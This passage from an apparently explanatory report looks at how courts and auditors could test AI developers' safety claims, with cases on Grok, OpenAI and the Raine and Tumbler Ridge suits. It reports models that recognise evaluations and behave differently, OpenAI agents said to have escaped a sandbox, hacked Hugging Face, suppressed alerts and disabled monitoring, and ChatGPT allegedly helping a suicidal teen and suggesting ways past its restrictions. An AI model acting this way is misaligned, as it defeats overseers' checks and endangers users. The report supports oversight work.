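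Lawmakers have proposed separate presumptions about training data. A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would presume that a developer had used a protected work if some sign in the model's development, deployment or output made this plausible. In the United States, the TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena training records. If the developer did not comply, the court would presume that it had copied the work. Under both proposals, the developer could present evidence to the contrary.

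Developers object that such laws would make them prove a negative. Even an honest company might struggle to show that it never used a book, because a search of the training data may miss an excerpt or a reworded copy. Developers also warn of speculative claims and the exposure of trade secrets. Speculative claims are a real risk if weak evidence can trigger the presumption. If a statistical test with a 5% false positive rate were enough, the owners of 100,000 unused works could obtain about 5,000 mistaken presumptions. The American proposal is less open to this objection, because a developer could avoid the presumption by complying with the subpoena. Protective orders can address much of the concern about trade secrets.

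A presumption of use would not have helped Getty with its training claim in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, because Stability admitted using at least some of Getty's images to train Stable Diffusion, its image generator. But British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom, and Stability said the training had taken place on computers in the United States. In December 2023 the High Court in London refused to dismiss the claim early, partly because public statements by Stability's chief executive at the time left some doubt about where Stability had trained the model. Getty dropped the claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

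In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, holding that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the images. She did find limited trademark infringement where early versions had reproduced Getty's watermarks. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point. To revive the training claim, Getty would have needed evidence of where Stability's computers and engineers were, or a law under which the court would presume both where the training took place and that it used Getty's pictures.

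## What would it take to test a safety claim?

Getty's training claim depended on where Stability had trained its model. What a claimant has to prove about a safety claim depends just as much on how the claim is worded. A company could use its files to prove "We tested this model for dangerous advice", but it could probably never prove "this model never gives dangerous advice", though the two may sound alike in an announcement.

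### Five types of safety claim

| Type | Example | What could refute it | What could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | "We tested for this before release" | Records or testimony showing that staff skipped the test or ran it later | Dated test logs, staff messages, an outside evaluator's account |
| Rate | "Fewer than one reply in 10,000 is harmful" | A representative sample with clearly more failures | A large representative sample with few or none |
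| Absolute | "It never reveals a user's address" | One authenticated failure | No number of tests is enough by itself |
| Comparison | "Safer than the last version" | The same tests on both versions, with the new one doing worse | The same tests, with an improvement too large to be chance |
| General assurance | "It is safe" | Little, unless the context gives "safe" a specific meaning | The same |

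A process claim can be true of a dangerous model, and it may cover less than readers assume. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its platform every year. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X had not assessed Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the platform, in any of its three annual reports. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could truthfully say it had assessed its risks each year, but the reports would not support a claim that it had assessed Grok's. Vergnolle argues that the law required X to include Grok. The article gives no reply from X, and the European Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026.

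Checking whether a new version of a model is safer than the old one can take thousands of prompts. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of risky prompts and the new one on 0.5%. A tester would need about 4,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, with a 5% false positive rate. The tester would also need access to the old version, which the developer may have retired.

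General assurances are the hardest to challenge in court. US judges often treat a vague boast as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable buyer would take as a statement of fact. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that, on its own, the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was only opinion. In *Castrol v. Pennzoil* (1993), another appeals court held that Pennzoil's claim to outperform leading motor oils against viscosity breakdown was not puffery, because laboratory tests could measure it. By the same reasoning, "our most responsible model yet" is closer to puffery than "blocks 99% of requests for weapons advice," which tests could check.

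In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that a company may be liable for a sincere opinion if it misleads investors by leaving out facts about how it reached that opinion. An executive who tells investors "we believe the model is safe" may therefore be liable if nobody had tested it. The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. It could act against a developer that advertised a failure rate it had never measured, and it would not have to prove the true rate.

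### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a model has probability *p* of failing on any one trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, a tester can ask how high *p* could be before a clean run became less than 5% likely. The answer comes from solving

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

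Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns that seeing no cases does not prove a treatment harmless. A thousand tests of a chatbot without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

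The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. A hundred trials without a failure are consistent with a 3% failure rate, but they are no reason to think the rate is near 3%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make side effects nobody has observed look more common than they are.

One authenticated failure refutes a claim that a model never fails, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the model fails. If a tester sees one failure in 1,000 trials, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. That result would contradict a claimed rate of one in a million but not one in 10,000. A harmful reply that a user posts online is even weaker evidence about the rate, because nobody knows how many conversations it came from. A service that fails in one in a million conversations would produce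 about 1,000 failures in a billion conversations, so a reporter could find dozens even if the company had claimed that rate accurately.

### Why a clean result can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the test prompts resemble what real users type. Suppose a chatbot fails in 5% of long conversations and never in short ones, and a fifth of real conversations are long. It would pass 1,000 short tests, which would suggest a failure rate of at most 0.3%, but it would fail in 1% of real conversations.

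Repeating a prompt does not help much with this problem. A tester who sends 50 prompts 20 times each has 1,000 replies, but has seen how the model handles only 50 situations. If the model always passes or always fails on a given prompt, the sample size is 50 and the upper limit on the failure rate is 6%. Scoring errors raise the limit too. Testers often use a second model to mark the replies, and if it catches only 60% of failures, 1,000 apparently clean trials are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 0.5%.

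Many safety testers keep changing a prompt until something fails, rather than sampling prompts at random. This works well for refuting an absolute claim but poorly for estimating a failure rate. The results can still matter for a claim about attackers, who also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past a safeguard, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

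The safeguard may also be a filter outside the model, and it may not cover every product. In January 2026, X stopped Grok's public account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for the New York Times that the restriction did not cover Grok's own app or website. xAI also said it had blocked such images in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Insurance Journal (2026). A tester could therefore find such images blocked on X but not in the app, or in one country but not in another.

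### Models that recognise a test

A standard test can be badly misleading when the product can detect it, as happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University published measurements of diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, although the model had passed its laboratory tests. The company first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In September 2015 it admitted to regulators that its software detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emissions controls fully only during those tests. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

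AI models can also recognise tests, even without being programmed to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). The score was the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

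The researchers put the question to the models directly, so these scores show what a model can recognise when asked. It may not consider the question otherwise. The records of real use came from public collections, which may not match any company's traffic. Scores also varied depending on which company's model had written the replies in a record.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites other evidence, from inside the models. Signs that they recognized a test appeared on about 26% of the problems in one coding test and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude that users had agreed to share.

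A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a safety claim only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic altered the internal computations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less inclined to say it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

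Even a model that doesn't mention being tested may behave differently because of the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes research suggesting that what models learn about tests in training may make them act more safely without mentioning it.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it shows no failures in 1,000 trials. If it recognised a random 26% of them, applying the rule of three to the other 740 still gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on its failure rate. If it recognised 90%, the bound rises to 3%. But recognition is unlikely to be random. If the model recognises every prompt about weapons as a test and misses only the harmless ones, the trials give no upper bound on how often it would help a real user build a weapon.

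The equivalent of Volkswagen's road test would be a test that uses real conversations. OpenAI researchers have proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having a new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that such conversations still carry traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies, even after several turns are replaced. The method also requires real conversations, most of which are held by developers. An outsider can write prompts in the style of an ordinary user, but that is still a test, whereas anyone could drive a Volkswagen on a public road.

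The comparison with Volkswagen does not hold for blame. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests, and the company's code and internal messages could prove it. A developer whose model learned to recognise tests may sincerely believe the results. To show otherwise, a claimant would need evidence that staff knew about the problem when the company made the safety claim.

### How many sexualised images did Grok make?

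Outsiders were able to measure Grok's behaviour on X because the chatbot posted its images in public. In late December 2025 users began asking it to alter photographs of women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. It classified them with the help of AI and scaled up the results. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the figures:

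| CCDH's category | Images in the sample | Share | Estimate for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised, adults and children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised, likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The sample was large enough to keep sampling error small for the larger estimate, which has a 95% interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so its interval is proportionally much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither estimate is precise enough to justify printing it to the last digit.

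Classification errors could matter more. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on an AI news site, says that CCDH's software had an F1 score of 95% at identifying sexualised images. An F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged images that are correct, with recall, the share of relevant images that the software flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The corrected count is the original count multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If precision and recall are equal, the errors cancel and the count stays at three million. But an F1 score of 95% is also compatible with perfect recall and a precision of about 90%, which would lower the count to 2.7 million, or with perfect precision and a recall of about 90%, which would raise it to 3.3 million. Classification could therefore add about ten times as much uncertainty as sampling.

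The F1 score doesn't measure how well the software judged age. If the software had mistaken 0.5% of the sexualised adults for children, those errors would account for about 64 of the 101 images. Human checking can remove such mistakes, and a CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed" (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*). But reviewers who looked only at flagged images would still have missed any children the software overlooked.

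CCDH defined "sexualised" broadly, including photorealistic images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses. The group did not look at the prompts, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from images of people who don't exist, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. The total is therefore not a count of people whose pictures Grok altered without consent.

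Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for The New York Times by running two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model detected women and the other detected sexual content, and people checked a selection of the results. The team concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. This is lower than CCDH's figure partly because it leaves out men and children. Both estimates support a finding that Grok made sexualised images on a very large scale, but they can't be averaged because they measured different things.

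A third count, covering the first days, had similar results. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the research group AI Forensics, found that 53% of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. Bouchaud judged that 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. This is consistent with CCDH's figure of 0.5%, which covered only children in sexualised images.

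Officials quickly used these numbers. California's attorney general cited an analysis that matches Bouchaud's when demanding that xAI stop, in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. State attorneys general quoted the Times estimate, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the image tool without proper safeguards. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that the investigation cited CCDH's estimate. The finding would hardly depend on whether the total was 2.7 or 3.3 million, since it concerned missing safeguards.

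The estimate changed as people repeated it. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* reports that a class action complaint gave CCDH's sample as 200,000 images, ten times its real size. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's figure was a central estimate, so the true number could be lower. CCDH's category also included images of children in swimwear, which may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

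X and xAI did not respond to the Times's questions about the estimates. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and it restricted the tool twice in January. Elon Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." Part of that is a claim about what Musk knew, which only messages or testimony could test. The rest sounds absolute, so one authenticated Grok image of a naked child would refute it. CCDH's 101 images do not settle the matter because CCDH counted a wider category of images.

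Another of CCDH's results is easier to compare with X's promise of zero tolerance. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. That is evidence about what X did after the images appeared, though it doesn't show whether X's staff had seen them.

CCDH counted images that Grok had made, so its estimate cannot show how often Grok refused. If users sent five million requests for sexualised images and Grok made three million, its safeguards stopped 40% of requests. If users sent 100 million requests and Grok made the same number of images, the safeguards stopped 97%. Outsiders could tell which was closer only from xAI's output logs. The logs would also cover images that users made privately in the app and on the website, which no outsider could sample.

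### What access to the weights would add

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that audits relying on black-box access are not rigorous enough. Their main objection is that a finite number of prompts can reveal failures but can't prove there are none without further assumptions. Black-box testers also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, so they can't tell from a refusal which of the two blocked the request.

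Testers who have a model's weights can search for failures more efficiently. They can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the output and have software choose the changes that make a harmful reply more likely. This search often produces strings of apparent nonsense that no person would think to type. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running it on a model with public weights and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed models.

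Testers could also train the model a little further on harmful examples to see whether it has lost a dangerous ability or only learned to refuse. A few such examples can undo much of a model's safety training. Testers could examine the model's internal computations too. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If nothing there distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be better evidence against pandering than any set of sample replies.

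A developer's test results can point an auditor to known weaknesses, and copies of the model from before and after a fix can show whether the fix worked. An auditor checking claims about the developer's process, such as whether it tested a model before release, would depend almost entirely on internal records, and access to the model's weights would add little.

Google took the opposite view in 2021, when the EU was drafting the AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input and output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur make a more modest case for black-box tests, which work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor should get that deeper access.

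Developers worry most that weights or trade secrets will leak. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors can work through a special interface or on the developer's premises, without taking copies away. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites on similar terms, and financial auditors work under confidentiality duties. Developers sometimes accept such arrangements, as Anthropic did when it let METR work inside the company.

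Researchers also cannot yet read a large model's weights well enough to rule out a type of failure, so white-box access would not let them prove an absolute claim either. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretation tools are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem. White-box access is most clearly useful for the test-recognition problem, because it would let outsiders alter a model's internal computations, as Anthropic did, which they cannot do through a chat window. A large random sample of output logs would usually be more useful than the weights for estimating how often a failure occurs in ordinary use.

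### Testing a model while its weights stay secret

Secure hardware could let an auditor test a model without seeing it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system built on trusted execution environments, parts of a computer whose contents are encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read them. The developer loads the weights and the auditor loads the test questions, and neither can see what the other supplied. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement of which model, code and questions produced the result. The parties publish the statement so that users can check that they are using the model that passed.

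This would prevent the developer from training the model on the questions in advance or quietly substituting another version afterwards. It would not improve a poor set of questions or stop the model from detecting that it was being tested.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. Someone with those keys could forge a signed statement. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the audit runs in its own data centre, so a court or regulator would do better to have a neutral party host the test.

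Cryptographic proofs do not rely on hardware. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that identifies the weights without disclosing them. The developer can later prove that a reply came from those weights without revealing anything else about them. Anyone can check the proof, and forging one should be practically impossible.

The obstacle is the amount of computing required. In 2024, the research system zkLLM could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, one machine would take about ten days to produce proofs for 1,000 test prompts, and about 85 years for the three million needed to support a claim of one failure in a million. Later systems are faster and developers could use many machines, but the developers' largest models are many times bigger. No leading developer has publicly reported using either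 method to certify a safety test of its flagship model.

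## What have cases about safety claims established so far?

As far as is publicly known, no US court has decided after a trial whether a leading developer's claim about the safety of a closed model was true. Several cases raise the question, and their best-established facts come mainly from the companies' own disclosures and users' conversations.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents involving its AI agents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight, that its monitoring was robust, and that its sandboxes, or isolated test environments, were strong enough to stop models breaking out. The state calls these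 assurances misleading.

The introduction to the complaint paraphrases OpenAI's assurances, but their original wording could decide the case. If OpenAI said only that it monitored its agents, it could defend that statement by showing that it had a monitoring system, even one that worked badly. But a single escape would refute a claim that its sandboxes prevented escapes.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a fuller statement, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. If the independent report is METR's, it doesn't address the state's main accusation, because METR's remit excluded whether the safeguards were adequate.

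### What the state's evidence consists of

OpenAI has disclosed the basic facts of the attack. It announced on 21 July that its AI had escaped from a sandbox and reached Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

OpenAI also says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. This account helps the company deny that it knowingly let the attack continue. But it is strong evidence against any claim of constant oversight, since the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

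California says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At a press conference, Attorney General Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). OpenAI allegedly made this admission privately to Bonta's office, and its public reply neither confirms nor disputes the number. Outsiders therefore don't know whether OpenAI used the words "lost control", or whether the 80 include minor episodes.

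Outsiders also don't know how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty losses of control in a million tests would be one in 12,500, while 80 in 8,000 would be one in 100. The total would matter a great deal if OpenAI had claimed that escapes were rare, but less if it had promised that its agents could not escape.

Some of OpenAI's disclosures came too late to show what it knew before the attack. The Associated Press reports that the state cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a November research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. Both are evidence that supervision is difficult, but to use them against statements OpenAI made before July, the state would need to show that staff already knew of the weaknesses then.

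Other organisations can supply evidence that doesn't depend on OpenAI's account. The state says OpenAI and third parties have identified further attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases holding health information. The victims' server records could show when the agents arrived and what they did, but not who at OpenAI was watching. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or restrain them through prompts. That testimony describes the industry and does not establish what OpenAI was doing in July.

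The accusations about OpenAI's state of mind rest mostly on inference. The state says the company put growth ahead of safety, broke its own internal policies and should have foreseen the attack. It also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would mean staff knew of the danger, whereas missing them would mean the monitoring was poor. Only alerts, messages and testimony could show which happened.

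### The subpoenas

California Attorney General Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in August and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office sued about seven weeks later. The state says OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications", and had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

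The public can't yet judge this dispute, because it depends on what the subpoenas asked for, when the answers were due and what objections OpenAI raised. Seven weeks is a short time to collect and review a large company's records, but OpenAI could presumably have produced a list of known incidents sooner. Even if OpenAI obstructed the investigation, that would not prove its earlier assurances false. The state can now also seek the records through discovery in the lawsuit.

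### What California would still have to prove

The state makes all its factual allegations "based on information and belief". Florida, which sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, claims personal knowledge of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else on information and belief. It alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. In October, OpenAI responded to lawsuits by several states by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

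California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans business practices likely to deceive the public. To win its claim about OpenAI's safety assurances, the state must prove what OpenAI said and that it was false or misleading at the time. It does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statement. OpenAI could argue that its assurances covered released products, not research. The state says OpenAI deliberately omits or removes some safeguards during experiments, so a statement about ChatGPT's protections might be true but not apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

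The public-nuisance claim needs different evidence. The state would have to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. OpenAI might reply that the attacks harmed particular organisations rather than the public as a whole. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. If a court applied that reasoning to OpenAI, messages showing what staff knew before July would matter much more to this claim than to the one about misleading statements.

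California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total can depend more on how a court counts violations than on the maximum for each one. In a 2022 case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, calculated by counting individual misleading communications.

A judge will normally decide the Unfair Competition Law claim without a jury, and either side can request a written explanation. The judge could therefore specify which assurances were false and why, details that a jury's verdict often omits. Any judgment is a long way off. OpenAI has 30 days after being served to respond to the complaint, so its answer was not yet due in early December.

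### What SB 53 forbids

California also has a law that specifically addresses false safety claims, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also publish a framework for handling such risks, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with that framework.

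According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The rule concerns what a company said about the risk, so it could apply even if the Hugging Face attack caused less than $1 billion in damage. It would not cover assurances about ordinary bugs or bad medical advice.

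Lawmakers weakened SB 53's rule against false statements before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The state could now prove that a statement was false and still lose. Good faith is not a defence under the Unfair Competition Law, but it would take 400 violations at $2,500 each to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53.

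The law also creates records that could help test a company's claims. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months according to the National Law Review. Because the summaries are confidential, only officials could compare them with a company's public statements, for example if it told the state that its sandboxes were weak but told the public that they were strong.

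Developers must also report certain safety incidents. *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (Regulatory Oversight, 2025) lists among these cases in which a model deceptively bypasses its developer's controls outside testing and significantly increases catastrophic risk. The statute itself exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", not all testing. OpenAI designed its hacking test to make agents break into assigned targets, not to evade the company's own controls, so the exemption might not cover the escape.

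No enforcement action under SB 53's rule on false statements is publicly known. The heading of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California as still making basic choices about how to apply SB 53, including how detailed the published frameworks should be.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied, because the framework required the safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. Outsiders could see the problem without access to the model, but a company could cite an ambiguous framework to argue that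 its statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### What Adam Raine's conversations can show

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that his parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his death. In a blog post that day, OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, but acknowledged that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions". This admission is useful evidence about ChatGPT in general, but it doesn't establish what went wrong in Adam's conversations.

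Adam's parents had access to his conversations. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended the conversations or alerted anyone. The parents filed before discovery, so their lawyers may have obtained these scores by running OpenAI's public moderation tool on saved messages. OpenAI's records could show whether its live system produced the same scores at the time. If it did not, the figures would show only that OpenAI's technology could have detected the content.

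OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. The company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had been at risk for several years before using it.

Both sides' counts could be correct. A chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and undermine that advice in the next, so the number of referrals is weak evidence that its replies were safe overall. A jury would need to read the replies in order.

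Proving that OpenAI detected the danger would not establish that a better safeguard would have saved Adam. Suppose that ending the conversation and alerting a parent would prevent 30% of deaths among users whose messages were flagged. Without other evidence, the chance that this would have saved a particular user who died would also be 30%, which is below the civil standard of proof. No reliable figure like this is publicly known for any chatbot safeguard. Evidence about Adam, such as how he responded to earlier warnings or whether his parents could have intervened, could raise or lower the estimate.

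Flags also predict suicide poorly. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI could argue that its staff can't investigate all of them. Adam's parents could reply that ending a conversation requires no staff, and that hundreds of flags on one teenager's account are much stronger evidence of danger than a single flag.

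The parents also rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models. In an amended complaint in October 2025, they said that OpenAI had once instructed its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 it instructed them not to end such conversations. Dated versions of the rules are good evidence that OpenAI changed its instructions, but they don't show why. OpenAI might say that an abrupt refusal could leave a suicidal person more isolated. Drafts and staff messages would help establish whether that was its reason at the time.

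Other families dispute OpenAI's claims about testing before release. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, into a week. OpenAI told The Washington Post in 2024 that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners on safety. Test logs could show how long the testing took. Experts would have to judge whether a week was enough, and a rushed test might still have found the problem that later hurt someone.

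The Lines complaint also quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-4o's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it released on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine died. The quotation may help someone who used that version, but it is not evidence about the version Adam used.

No verdict in *Raine* is publicly known. Tech Justice Law says a number of similar cases were joined in San Francisco Superior Court in February 2026. Rulings there on what evidence OpenAI must hand over could therefore affect many families.

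### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI has acknowledged that it spotted a problem months before the February 2026 shooting. It removed one of the ChatGPT accounts of the shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, in June 2025 for breaking its rules, but a second stayed active, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT engaged with her violent fantasies.

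The Wall Street Journal reported after the shooting that about a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed the account in 2025 and some had wanted to tell the police. OpenAI said the activity had not met its threshold for telling the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It later said it would refer such an account to the police under its new rules, and Altman apologised for not alerting them. These statements are good evidence that OpenAI considered the account and chose not to report it, but they are not admissions that a report would have prevented the shooting.

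OpenAI said publicly in August 2025 that human reviewers looked at conversations in which users appeared to be planning to harm others, and that it "may" refer imminent threats to the police. Its decision in June was consistent with this cautious wording. The families could therefore have a stronger case that OpenAI's policy was negligent than that the company misdescribed it.

Banning an account may not stop the person from using a second one, so a company can truthfully say that it removed a dangerous user's account while that user keeps talking to its chatbot. According to The News International, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT allegedly suggested ways around its safety restrictions after the ban. The conversations that Judge Corley has ordered released could confirm or refute that allegation. OpenAI has promised to get better at detecting banned users who return.

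The plaintiffs need evidence about the police as well as about ChatGPT to show that a warning would have prevented the attack. Officers had already visited the family's home over mental-health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. OpenAI could argue that the police already knew of the danger and that a report from the company would have added little. The plaintiffs could argue that new evidence of violent plans might have led officers to take the guns away again. Police procedures and testimony from the officers would be better evidence of how the police would have responded than anything in the conversations.

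The court may also have to decide whether OpenAI owed the victims any legal duty. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI is not a therapist, and a court could rule for it because it owed no such duty, without finding that its safeguards worked.

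Human decisions can also undo an automated safeguard. In a separate suit, a California woman alleges that OpenAI's system flagged her ex-boyfriend for "mass casualty weapons" and blocked his account, but an employee restored it, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. Her lawyers say OpenAI agreed to suspend the account again but refused her other requests. If her allegations are true, testing only the detection software would have overstated how well the safeguard worked.

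### Texas and a published error rate

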